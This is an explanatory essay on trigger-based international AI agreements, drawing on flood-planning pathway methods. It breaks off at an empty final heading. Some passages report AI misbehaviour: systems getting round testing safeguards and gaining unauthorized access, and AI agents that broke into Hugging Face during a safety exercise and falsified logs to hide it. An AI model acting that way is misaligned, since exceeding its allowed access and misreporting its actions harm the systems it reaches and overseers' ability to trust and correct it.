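# Adaptive policy pathways and pre-agreed triggers for international AI agreements

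## What a trigger-based agreement is and why AI raises the question

A trigger-based agreement is a pact in which states decide now what each will do later if a specified event occurs. Flood planners already work this way. Because they cannot know how fast the sea will rise, they decide in advance which defence to build next and what change in water levels will trigger the work. A problem of timing raises the question of whether rival governments could bind themselves to AI rules in the same way, and that question remains open.

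Suppose governments adopt a binding AI rule before anyone knows which systems will prove dangerous. They might cap the computing power used to train one model, then find that developers can get the same ability with a tenth as much. The cap would then hold up harmless projects and miss dangerous ones. It would also be hard to undo, because the parties to a treaty normally have to agree on any change, and companies and ministries would already have planned around it.

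If governments instead wait until the danger is clear, some developments may already be irreversible. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone may have copied them, and no treaty can recall the copies. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described this problem in 1980. People know too little to steer a technology well while it is young, and by the time they know enough, steering it has become slow and expensive.

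AI makes both errors more likely. Experts disagree on how probable the various dangers are, how the systems work inside, and how to weigh the losses against the gains. Planners call this *deep uncertainty*. More study might settle some of these questions, but it takes time. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement by 22 political leaders, repeats a warning from scientists and executives that AI development could outpace the ability to manage its risks. Diplomacy also takes time, even when the aim is only to share information. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that a US-Chinese mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, which officials had discussed in September, was still not operational, though two months is a short time in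 diplomacy.

The third option is for states to negotiate the strict rule now but have it take effect only if somebody observes a condition described in the agreement. This makes disagreement about the facts less of an obstacle. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary can sign because it expects the condition never to arise, and a government that fears the danger gets a promise it could not otherwise obtain. The weakness is that the signatories must still guess early, with little knowledge, which observation will matter. If they choose badly, they will have written a wrong rule early after all, though it imposes little burden until it takes effect.

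An ordinary prohibition has no such condition. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a US-Chinese understanding of November 2026 that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. As he described it, that undertaking stays the same however capable AI systems become.

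### The parts of a triggered commitment

A triggered commitment has six parts, all of which can be illustrated by a barrier on a tidal river. In a hypothetical town, the quay floods when the river rises 3.0 metres above its usual level. The barrier takes two hours to close, and in a bad storm the river can rise 0.6 metres in that time.

The *signpost* is the quantity people monitor to see whether the present arrangements still work. Here it is the height of the water at the river mouth, which the town reads from two gauges. The *trigger* is the level of the signpost at which action must begin. The town sets it at 2.4 metres because if the gates started to move at 3.0 metres, they would close on a flooded quay. The *lead time* is the time from the decision to act until the action works, here the two hours between those levels.

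The *measurer* is the person or body whose reading counts. A water board would be a better choice than a shipping firm that loses money whenever the gates close. The *decision rule* sets which readings require action. If both gauges show 2.4 metres or more for ten minutes, the duty officer starts closing the gates without needing permission. The *escalation step* is the action that the town wrote down beforehand, which here is to close the gates and keep ships waiting outside. The *rule for standing down* sets when the gates open again, which is after both gauges have stayed below 2.0 metres for an hour. The gap between 2.4 and 2.0 metres keeps the gates from opening and closing repeatedly while the water hovers near the trigger.

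Any of these parts can fail. Spray on the gauges may cause a *false alarm*, where the barrier closes unnecessarily and ships miss a tide. Silt in a gauge may cause a *missed signal*, where the river passes the trigger level but the barrier stays open. Lowering the trigger makes missed signals less likely but false alarms more likely.

The decision rule can fail less visibly. If the officer must ask the mayor before acting, and the mayor can refuse, the town has a warning system but no commitment to act. The France-led declaration on AI safety that Canada joined in late 2026 resembles this arrangement. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reported that the declaration's signatories, both governments and AI companies, promise "early warning systems" for serious incidents. The text is non-binding, so a warning obliges nobody to act.

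### States A and B

Imagine two rival states, A and B. Each is home to companies that build *frontier models*, the most capable AI models of their day. Each suspects that the other would cheat, and neither will accept strict limits now. They do agree on three escalation steps:

1. Each state reports AI incidents to the other.
2. The two states jointly test each new model before its developer releases it or uses it internally.
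3. Both states cap new training runs.

Reporting comes first because it costs the least, and each step adds to the ones before it.

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, nearly does so, or acts outside the limits its operators set. The 22 leaders gave recent examples of the last kind, in which systems got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems. A *training run* is the long computation that produces a model from data. Engineers measure its size by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations it takes (abbreviated FLOP). The cap in the third step would limit that number.

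A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, especially something dangerous such as breaking into a computer network. A and B tie their steps to a more general evaluation, a joint test of a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a time horizon of eight hours at 50% succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours.

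| Part | The river barrier | States A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Signpost | Height of the water at the river mouth | Time horizon of the most capable model in either state |
| Trigger | 2.4 metres | Three time horizons, each longer than the last |
| Measurer | The water board | A joint testing team |
| Decision rule | Both gauges at 2.4 metres for ten minutes: the officer starts the gates | A result at or above an agreed time horizon: the matching step binds both states |
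| Escalation step | The gates close | Incident reports, then joint testing, then the cap |
| Standing down | Both gauges below 2.0 metres for an hour | Open: A and B need a different measure here |

The last row is open because a state that has learned to build a model with a long time horizon does not forget how, whereas a river falls again after a storm. If A and B lifted the cap only when the time horizon dropped, they would never lift it. They would have to choose another condition for ending it, such as proof that new safeguards work or a date on which the cap lapses unless both renew it.

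The comparison with a river is also imperfect because A and B control the models being tested. Each may gain if its own models score just under the trigger, whereas nobody steers a river to keep its gauge low.

### What it takes to bind a state

A and B can make such promises in a speech, but to bind themselves in law they need a treaty, which is made in stages. *Signature* usually shows that a state accepts the text and intends to go further. Some agreements bind on signature alone, but important ones seldom do. *Ratification* is the formal act by which a state consents to be bound, commonly after its parliament approves. The treaty binds from its *entry into force*, often a fixed time after a stated number of states have ratified it. The *parties* are the states that have consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed*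 (2026) announced a signature in July, but a signature alone does not establish which states the agreement will bind or from what date.

These stages determine how useful a trigger is. If A and B ratify only the reporting duty and promise to negotiate the rest when the need arises, each trigger starts a new round of drafting, signing and ratifying, which adds to the lead time and may take years. If they ratify all three steps together, both parliaments will have consented to the cap before anyone has seen a reason for it, and the obligation will then depend only on the measurement. Legislators have reason to dislike this, because they would be voting on a restriction when nobody can tell them its date, cost or circumstances.

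### Where the idea comes from

The signpost began as a military planning tool. The US Army's Army 21 exercise looked up to 30 years ahead, at first by extending current trends into a likely future world. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a report for the Army by the non-profit research institution RAND, argued that this approach suits stable times such as the Cold War but misleads in very uncertain ones. In the method it proposed, planners start with an organisation's existing plan, list its assumptions, identify those that could fail within the planning period, and define a signpost for each. The report defines a signpost as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption".

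Along with signposts, the method uses shaping actions, which try to control whether an assumption fails, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it does. Dewar's later book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning*, narrows monitoring to assumptions that are both "load-bearing", meaning the plan would collapse without them, and vulnerable, meaning plausible events could break them.

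In their 1993 report, Dewar and his co-authors wrote that nothing done in the short term can show that a planning method works, and they counted theirs a success because Army planners found it useful. They also named a difficulty that applies directly to A and B, which is that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead. A planner watching an adversary always has to worry about being misled.

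Walker, Rahman and Cave brought the approach into public policy in 2001 as adaptive policymaking. A government adopts a basic policy immediately, along with signposts to watch and corrections to make when these reach critical values. The review *Adapt or Perish* (2013) traces the approach from there to Dutch water management, where the next change came after new national climate scenarios in 2006 forced authorities to revise plans based on the old ones. In 2010, Kwadijk and colleagues proposed that, instead of starting with what the climate will do, planners should first ask under what conditions a measure would stop meeting its objective, and then use scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arise. They called such a condition an *adaptation tipping point*. The term refers to the failure of a policy, which even gradual climate change can cause.

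*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combined the two lines of work in a seven-step method. The method centers on the *pathway*, a sequence of measures in which the next starts when the current one can no longer meet the objective. A and B's three steps are closer to a pathway plan, which lays out several successive measures from the start with alternatives at each stage, than to adaptive policymaking, which protects one basic plan with fixes prepared in advance.

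Later work defined triggers more precisely. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, distinguished the signpost, which specifies what to track, from its critical value, which some planners call the trigger. They also distinguished the familiar kind of monitoring, which checks whether a measure worked, from the kind adaptive plans need, which shows when to start the next measure. That start must be early enough to cover the measure's lead time, so that action comes neither too early nor too late. Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, held that such a system depends on detecting the change and making sure that somebody then acts.

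Flood planners have had an easier time with the second of these than states would, because their plans leave room for judgement. When the Dutch Delta Programme, the national plan for flood safety and fresh water, received signs that the sea might rise faster and higher than its scenarios assumed, it commissioned more research and, as of 2018, had not changed or sped up its measures. Haasnoot and colleagues consider that a proper response to an unclear signal, and they expect planners to revise signposts and critical values as knowledge grows. A single authority can do this on its own, but if A responded to a crossed trigger by ordering more research, B would call it a breach. A and B want both the planner's flexibility and a promise that the other side cannot bend, and every design choice in their agreement gives up some of one for the other.

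As of late November 2026, no known AI obligation between states escalates automatically. In a statement published by the President of the Republic of Finland, leaders have called for exploring a body that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

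## Drawing a pathway map, as flood planners do

Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, the method that Haasnoot, Kwakkel and their co-authors published in 2013, gives planners a diagram that looks like a metro map. Each line stands for a measure, such as a higher dike, and the stations show where planners can change to a different one. The work takes seven steps:

1. *Frame the problem.* Planners describe the system, choose a number that will tell them whether they are succeeding, and set a target for it. They also list what they cannot predict or agree on, and turn the list into scenarios, which are descriptions of several plausible futures.
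2. *Find the tipping points of the present arrangements.* Assuming that nobody does anything new, they work out under what conditions the number would miss its target.
3. *List further measures and find their tipping points.* They repeat the test for each candidate and drop those that achieve little.
4. *Assemble the pathways and score them.* They put the measures into sequences and discard any in which an early measure would block a later one. They compare the rest on cost, side effects and the freedom each leaves for later.
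5. *Design the strategy.* They choose what to do now, which later options to keep open, what preparations this takes and which signposts to watch.
6. *Implement* the first measures and the preparations.
7. *Monitor.* When a signpost reaches its trigger, they start the next measure, prepare for it or reconsider the plan.

Planners often go through the first five steps using only expert judgement, and build a detailed model afterwards.

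### Conditions first, dates second

Steps 2 and 3 put the failure condition before the date, as Kwadijk and colleagues proposed. This order helps because a new forecast then changes only the date.

Suppose a dike keeps a town safe until the sea has risen 50 centimetres. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, the dike fails after 100 years, and at 10 millimetres a year it fails after 50. If scientists then publish a new scenario of 20 millimetres a year, the planners add a third date, 25 years away, but the 50-centimetre limit stays the same.

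People who disagree about the forecast can therefore still agree on the condition. A and B could agree on the level of capability at which incident reports stop being enough, even if their estimates of when any model will reach it differ by a decade.

Planners can look for a tipping point from the bottom up or from the top down. In the bottom-up approach, they first identify the conditions under which a measure would fail, for example by stress-testing it in a model or asking engineers and residents what outcome would be unacceptable. They then use scenarios to estimate when those conditions might occur. If nobody can quantify the conditions, planners can still rank the measures by how much change each could withstand.

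Planners working top-down start with the scenarios, run each one through a model and note the year the target fails. This suits problems where several things change together, so no single quantity, such as sea level, describes the condition. But the map then shows only dates, with a separate time axis for each scenario, and planners must rerun the model for any new scenario.

### The Waas River

The method's developers illustrate the steps, working top-down, with an invented lowland river called the Waas. Ships carry most of the freight between the hinterland and a coastal port. In dry spells the water falls too low for them, so farm produce and industrial goods cannot move. The example does not cover floods.

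In the river's records, which the developers based on real Dutch data, ships could not sail on an average of 29 days a year over 25 years. The planners aim to keep this below 2% of the year, or about 7 days. They count a policy as failed if it misses the target four years in a row.

The main uncertainty is the climate, for which they take three scenarios from the Dutch meteorological institute: no climate change, moderate change with slightly wetter summers, and strong change with much drier summers. Because weather also varies by chance, they generate ten different hundred-year weather sequences for each scenario, giving 30 possible futures from 2000 to 2100.

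The planners then use a fast computer model to find when the present policy fails. In all three scenarios it fails in 2003, the earliest year the four-year rule allows, as expected with 29 days against a target of 7. The planners test four new measures. Two deepen the channel, and the other two replace the fleet with smaller vessels that can sail in shallower water.

| Measure | When it stops meeting the target |
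|---|---|
| Present policy | 2003 in every scenario |
| Medium-sized ships | 2004 |
| Small-scale dredging | Much later in the century, and sooner if summers become much drier |
| Small-scale dredging with medium-sized ships | Not before 2100, even in the driest scenario |
| Large-scale dredging | Not before 2100 in any scenario |
| Small ships | Not before 2100 in any scenario |

Most of these dates depend little on the climate scenario, but the date for small-scale dredging depends heavily on it, so monitoring is most useful for that measure.

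On the map, time runs from left to right. A grey line, the present policy, starts at the left edge and after four years reaches a terminal, where the policy fails. Four lines leave from a transfer station, marked by a circle. The lines for small ships and large-scale dredging both run to the right-hand edge without another stop. The yellow line, for medium-sized ships, almost immediately reaches its own terminal, and planners have to switch to one of the other three.

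The green line, for small-scale dredging, runs for decades before reaching its terminal. There, planners can switch to small ships or large-scale dredging, or they can keep dredging and add medium-sized ships. The map shows this combination as a dashed yellow and green line. Planners cannot travel back along a line, as they could on a metro, because the lines run through time.

The planners score the map's nine routes for the driest scenario. Changing to small ships immediately has a high initial cost and locks in the river's users. Immediate large-scale dredging also locks them in and means spending money on a deeper channel before anyone needs one. Most routes that begin with medium-sized ships are too expensive for a measure that lasts about a year. The three routes that begin with small-scale dredging score best because they cost relatively little and postpone the large investments.

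The strategy is therefore to start dredging on a small scale and keep the three later options open. To prepare, officials start measuring how often the river runs low, protect the environment against the effects of dredging, and find places to put the dredged soil. If the measurements later suggest that the next tipping point is near, they can require shipping companies to replace ageing vessels with smaller ones.

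A and B's agreement, drawn as a map like this, would be a single line with three stations. It has no branches, so if joint testing did not work, the two states could switch only to the cap.

### The Thames: a signal that moved a deadline

The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates that shuts high tides out of London. In 2012 the Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, published Thames Estuary 2100, a plan for the barrier and the flood defences upstream and downstream of it. Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2017), some of whom worked on the plan, describe it in *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management*. Together, the plan's options could cope with a rise in water levels of up to 2.7 metres by 2100, the planners' worst case. The planners expected to need a new barrier in about 2070 if levels rose by 90 centimetres.

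Staff track ten indicators, from sea level and river flows to the people and property in the floodplain. Under the Environment Agency's *Aims and objectives*, they review the indicators every five years and update the plan at least every ten. In the 2021 ten-year review, they found that sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated over the last few decades and that most defences were still in good condition but deteriorating faster, according to the Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews*.

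The Environment Agency then changed some of its dates and kept others, as set out in its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and in *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023).

| Deadline | 2012 plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide on the barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
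| Replace or upgrade the barrier | 2070 | 2070 |

According to *Tackling tidal flood risk*, the barrier's date stayed at 2070 because the sea was rising at about the rate planners had expected. The upstream date moved because operators were closing the barrier more often. Higher walls in London would let them leave the gates open on more tides.

On the Thames, officials changed a decision in response to a signal, though no trigger took effect automatically. They considered the readings in a scheduled review and judged that a deadline should move. Most of the building work is still to come, and the Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary* gives the owners of the upstream defences until 2050 to finish it.

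The agency also now allows 10 to 15 years for planning the downstream upgrades instead of 5, a change unrelated to the sea. Since the 2040 deadline has not moved, planning must begin five to ten years earlier than the agency once thought.

The barrier's own replacement date may also move forward. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that London would have to replace the barrier 20 years early, according to RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026). A second Russian summary, 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений*, puts the replacement between 2050 and 2060, 10 to 20 years early, and cites unnamed officials who blame wear from frequent use. Operators have closed the gates more than 220 times since 1983, and officials expect 50 closures a year by 2035. These are second-hand accounts of anonymous remarks,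 not a decision by the agency.

### The Netherlands: a signal that led to research

The Dutch Delta Programme brings together the national government, provinces, municipalities and regional water boards. In 2014 its planners sent parliament a proposal with 14 pathways to 2100. Parliament accepted it, and the state set aside €17 billion for the period to 2028. A Signal Group drawn from research institutes reports on new knowledge, changes in the climate and the economy, and what society wants. Officials review the regional strategies every six years and consider whether to revise the safety standards every twelve years.

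Bloemen and colleagues help to explain why the programme responded to signs of faster sea-level rise with research and did not change its measures. The safety standards that took effect in 2017 already assume the high end of the programme's scenarios for 2050, including a sea 35 centimetres higher, so a worrying measurement may still fall within what the standards allow for. In addition, by a rough estimate, about 60% of the case for investing in flood protection came from overdue maintenance and outdated standards, not from climate change.

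The programme has no tipping point to watch for on the coast, because crews protect the beaches by adding sand offshore and can adjust the amount each year as needed. For fresh water, planners tried to define tipping points but put the work on hold because the government's objectives were too vague for them to tell when a measure had failed. A and B would have the same problem, because "keep AI safe" is at least as vague as "keep enough fresh water".

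### New Zealand: a decision that came before the signal

New Zealand made the method central to its 2017 guidance for local councils on coastal hazards. The guidance covers how to design early warning signals, triggers and thresholds so that councils can act before damage occurs. Several councils have since adopted the method. Flood managers at the regional council for greater Wellington had begun to promote it after playing a game in which teams manage an imaginary river over a century of uncertain conditions.

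In the best-documented decision, on the Hutt River, planners showed that they could spread the measures over time, but residents asked for *managed retreat* soon, which meant moving people and buildings away to give the river room. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) reports that money was available then and might not have been later, and that residents thought it unfair to leave the affected households in years of uncertainty. Funding and fairness settled the matter before any trigger could. The review describes no New Zealand case in which a monitored level set off the next measure.

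### What a decade of studies found

Haasnoot and colleagues reviewed ten years of such work to learn what it had achieved. They collected the 1,442 papers in the Scopus database that cited any of three founding papers. Of these, 355 used the words "pathway" and "adapt" in the title, abstract or keywords. The reviewers kept those that contained a case study, a new method or a review of the field, and added 26 found in other ways. They analysed the resulting 238 papers in depth and also drew on planning documents, workshops and their own experience.

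The design has two weaknesses. Two of the four reviewers helped invent the method, and the search would miss planners who never cited the founding papers.

Of the 238 papers, 167 contained a case study. Residents, officials or other interested parties took part in 68 of these, although the reviewers warn that taking part does not show that a plan followed. Only 18 papers named indicators to monitor, and 13 of those (about one in twenty of all the papers) also gave the values that would start the next measure. Most of those values were inputs to a computer model.

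The evidence that the method helps people plan is fairly good. Parliament or government approved both the Dutch and the Thames plans, and Bloemen and colleagues credit the pathways with keeping the decisions moving. In a 2013 survey of attendees at a Delta Programme congress, 72% of the 645 respondents thought the programme had connected short-term decisions with long-term objectives. Fewer, 47%, judged the pathways themselves positively, and 15% felt unable to judge them.

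A finding from Lakes Entrance, a small coastal town in Australia, is more directly relevant to A and B. Researchers there worked with residents to tie later measures to changes residents would notice. Even self-described climate sceptics accepted the cheap first precautions and agreed that reaching a trigger would show them something had to be done. This supports the argument that a conditional promise can win over people who dispute the danger. But the sceptics had agreed only in a discussion group, and nobody had yet asked them to pay for a costly measure.

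Most of this evidence is participants' opinions, and many of the people reporting it ran the programmes themselves. None of it compares places that used pathways with similar places that planned conventionally. In an earlier review, *Adaptation pathways*, Werners, Wise and colleagues (2021) judged the method's usefulness still unproven, especially in practice.

There is much less evidence that planners carry out the switches they agreed in advance. Haasnoot and colleagues conclude that "few pathways once developed have been fully implemented globally". They say this is because most planning law expects a fixed plan, decision-makers do not like to leave developers uncertain about the rules, and developers want quick returns from officials who face short political cycles. The method is also young, and many switches are not due for decades, so the lack of completed switches does not prove that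 they will fail. The revised upstream deadline on the Thames remains the best example of planners changing a pathway plan in response to its monitoring.

### What practitioners find difficult

The first difficulty that Bloemen and colleagues list is finding the tipping point, partly because of natural variation. Peak river flows differ so much from year to year that even rapid climate change could take three to four decades to show up reliably in the measurements. If planners waited that long, a measure that takes decades to build would come late. One answer is to monitor something steadier that changes along with the quantity of interest. For the Rhine, researchers have suggested falling summer flows as an early sign of change in the winter peaks.

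Practitioners also struggle to tell which measure is working, or whether one weakens another, when several run at once. A and B would have this problem from their second step onwards. If reported incidents fell after joint testing began, the testing might have worked, or companies might have become slower to report.

Small steps can also make a later large one harder. Each time engineers raise a dike, they put more money into the old system, which makes it harder to abandon. Pathway plans usually put the cheap measures first and the drastic ones last, as A and B do with their cap, so the hardest switch comes when people have invested most in avoiding it. Practitioners often say that governments take drastic measures only after a disaster. New York, for instance, moved from gradual adjustments towards larger ones after Hurricane Sandy in 2012.

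The last difficulty is keeping authorities committed. When the Delta Programme began carrying out its strategies and handed responsibilities back to ministries and local governments, 43% of those surveyed worried that it would lose its ability to adapt. Haasnoot and colleagues report that some groups in Los Angeles distrusted adaptive plans as a way to put off hard decisions, because current officials could not commit their successors to act. They also report that Swedish planners who had worked through the method used their new understanding of the uncertainty to justify fixed measures, and were partly unwilling to prescribe future actions that might be hard to enforce. US courts have rejected adaptive water plans because agencies did not specify how they would meet their legal duties.

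The Dutch dealt with some of this by giving the programme long-term funding and a basis in law, which they could do because one state controlled both the money and the legislation. Most pathway studies similarly assume a single planner acting for everyone's good, and Haasnoot and colleagues name this as a gap in the research. A and B have no such planner, and each would have to trust the other's future governments to make the switch.

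## Finding out when each kind of AI rule would stop working

A and B cannot agree on when to switch from one step to the next until they know what each step is meant to achieve and what would make it fail. To use the flood planners' method, they must replace "keep AI safe" with objectives specific enough that people can tell when a rule fails to meet one. Most rules that governments and researchers have discussed fall into four kinds.

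| Kind of rule | Objective | It stops working when |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Other states learn of an incident in time to act | The harm comes before the report |
| Training-compute threshold | The rule covers every model with dangerous abilities | Developers can reach the same abilities with less compute than the threshold |
| Testing before release | Testers find dangerous abilities before they do harm | The harm arises during training, testing or internal use |
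| Limit on release | Dangerous abilities stay away from people who would misuse them | Models that anyone can download have the same abilities |

### Reporting duties

An incident report helps another state prevent harm only if there is time to notice the incident, report it and react before it does its damage.

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, ran on OpenAI's models. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the break-in happened during a safety exercise, and the agents falsified logs to try to conceal it. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A government relying on OpenAI's account would have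 had to wait at least a week after the attack ended to learn who was responsible.

Whether a late report counts as a failure depends on the objective. The US-Chinese notification mechanism is supposed to keep AI incidents and misunderstandings from growing into national security crises, and so far officials have relied mostly on direct contact between senior people, as VOA reported in November. A report can still serve that purpose if it arrives after the damage, as long as it arrives before the other side retaliates.

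How well reporting prevents damage depends heavily on which events a state must report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expected the two governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's trigger would produce a report only after some harm had occurred, so the report could only limit the spread. Triolo's would leave a chance to prevent harm but require many more reports. Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a government could pass on only what its companies chose to tell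 it.

### Training-compute thresholds

A training-compute threshold applies a rule to every model that took more than a set number of operations to train. Regulators use it as a first filter because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and because compute is easier to measure than danger. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the levels that lawmakers and researchers have chosen. The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Proposals for international agreements mostly start lower, at 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP.

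A compute threshold becomes less effective as engineers find ways to train models with less computation. If developing an ability takes *C* operations today and training becomes *g* times more efficient every year, it will take *C*/*gᵗ* operations after *t* years. That number falls below a threshold *T* after ln(*C*/*T*)/ln(*g*) years.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the average gain at threefold a year, a figure taken from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. They warn that the average hides jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed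 by a factor of 7.2. The table therefore shows both the threefold average and an assumed sixfold year.

| Yearly efficiency gain | What took 10²⁵ FLOP takes a year later | After two years | Time until it takes a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 15 months |

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and they estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. If training efficiency triples each year, developers could train an equally able model below that limit after about 15 months, or after about nine months if efficiency grows sixfold each year.

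The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the threshold, but every cut brings in smaller developers and smaller machines. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal for a review at least once a year and another for revisions as often as every couple of months. To keep pace with a threefold yearly gain, a yearly review would have to cut the threshold by two thirds each time, and a two-monthly one by about 17%. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip. By their reasoning, that limit too would have to fall by two thirds each year to give the same assurance, which would take it below a single chip after three years. They expect ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, so they would also restrict research into better training methods.

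Lowering the threshold also doesn't limit abilities that developers add by other means. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report 2026's finding that substantial recent gains came from further training after the main run and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, and concludes that rules tied only to the scale of training are probably incomplete. Scher and colleagues partly allow for this with a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models.

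There is also no agreement on where the threshold should start. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues list differ by a factor of 10,000, or more than eight years of efficiency gains at threefold a year.

### Testing before release

Testing before release protects the public if the danger begins when outsiders get access. The Hugging Face break-in began before that, while the developer was still examining its models. A test can cause harm if the system can escape the test environment.

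A and B wrote their second step more broadly, so that joint testing comes before internal use as well as release. This closes part of the gap, because a company could otherwise run a dangerous model on its own computers for months. The step still does not cover training or the tests themselves. Scholefield and colleagues would have public testers examine models during development, at intervals the testers approve. Scher and colleagues would let an international technical body ask for *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved partway through training, and pause the run if the checkpoints look worrying.

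For some abilities, even that would be late. Scher and colleagues argue that once developers have trained a model that can cause catastrophe simply by running, governments must control every use of it, which takes far more intrusive measures than controlling training. They think the same holds for a model that can automate much of AI research, since it could find ways to train with less compute and so defeat compute limits.

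Tests can also miss the capabilities they look for. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of prompts can change results considerably, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think its evaluations can certify a system as safe. They also report researcher Luca Righetti's argument that such tests are better at ruling out danger than at proving it. A model that cannot answer hard biology questions is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, but one that can may still be of little use to an amateur. A and B could therefore expect most disputes to be over high scores, which would trigger their cap.

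### Limits on release

A developer that finds a dangerous ability can keep the model private or offer it only to vetted customers. This limit works until somebody else publishes a model with the same ability, so it lasts for as long as the best downloadable models lag behind the restricted ones.

Scher and colleagues' closest figures, from 2025, are for countries rather than downloadable models. They estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without making others comply, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These estimates are rough, but they are relevant to downloadable models because some of the companies trying to catch up publish their weights, as DeepSeek did with R1.

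If the pursuing companies are six months behind, a release limit that A adopted in January would stop working in July unless those companies accepted it too. A and B can bind their own companies but not a company in a third state, so meeting this condition depends partly on people outside the agreement.

### A map for A and B

Once A and B have failure conditions, they can draw their three steps as flood planners would. The figures below are invented. Suppose that the best model today has a time horizon of 10 hours. The two states judge that incident reports will be enough only until a model reaches 40 hours, and joint testing only until one reaches 160 hours. They then cap new training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP, when a 160-hour model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The cap fails when developers can train such a model within it.

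The method calls for several scenarios, and there is good reason to make them differ widely. According to Xavier, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, drew up AI scenarios to 2030 ranging from a plateau to accelerated progress and found too little evidence to rule any of them out. In this report's slow scenario, the time horizon doubles and training efficiency triples every year. In the fast one, the time horizon doubles every four months and training efficiency increases sixfold every year.

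| Line on the map | Condition that ends it | Slow scenario | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports alone | A model reaches 40 hours | Month 24 | Month 8 |
| Reports and joint testing | A model reaches 160 hours | Month 48 | Month 16 |
| Reports, testing and the cap | Developers can train a 160-hour model with 10²⁵ FLOP | Month 73 | Month 31 |

A and B's cap eventually stops working, after only 15 months in the fast scenario, whereas the most drastic measures on the Waas do not. A map that ends with the cap is therefore unfinished. A and B could extend the map by lowering the cap or by restricting research as Scher and colleagues propose. They could also use the time before the cap stops working to meet a condition for lifting it. Scher and colleagues suggest several, including strong controls on misuse and a research field with years of success in making AI systems pursue the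 goals people intend. These could fill the row on standing down that A and B left open.

Each step also affects which later ones remain available. Reporting costs little, keeps nearly every later step available, and gives both states a record of incidents and officials who know each other. But it does not stop a company from publishing a model's weights, which no later step can undo. Joint testing happens while the developer still holds the weights, so the two states can still choose to allow release, delay it or restrict access. This suggests adding a line for release limits to their agreement, which would leave from the second station and cost much less than the cap. Release limits would stop working when downloadable models caught up with the restricted ones.

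The cap slows the growth in ability, so reporting and testing, which continue alongside it, work for longer. But A and B can move to the cap only if they know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues give a timetable for locating them, starting when an agreement enters into force. Authorities would find clusters equivalent to more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the remainder above 16 within two years. This timetable assumes that governments have tracked the large clusters beforehand. In the fast scenario the cap is due in month 16, so A and B would have to start counting chips while reporting was still their only obligation.

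### Where the comparison with rivers breaks down

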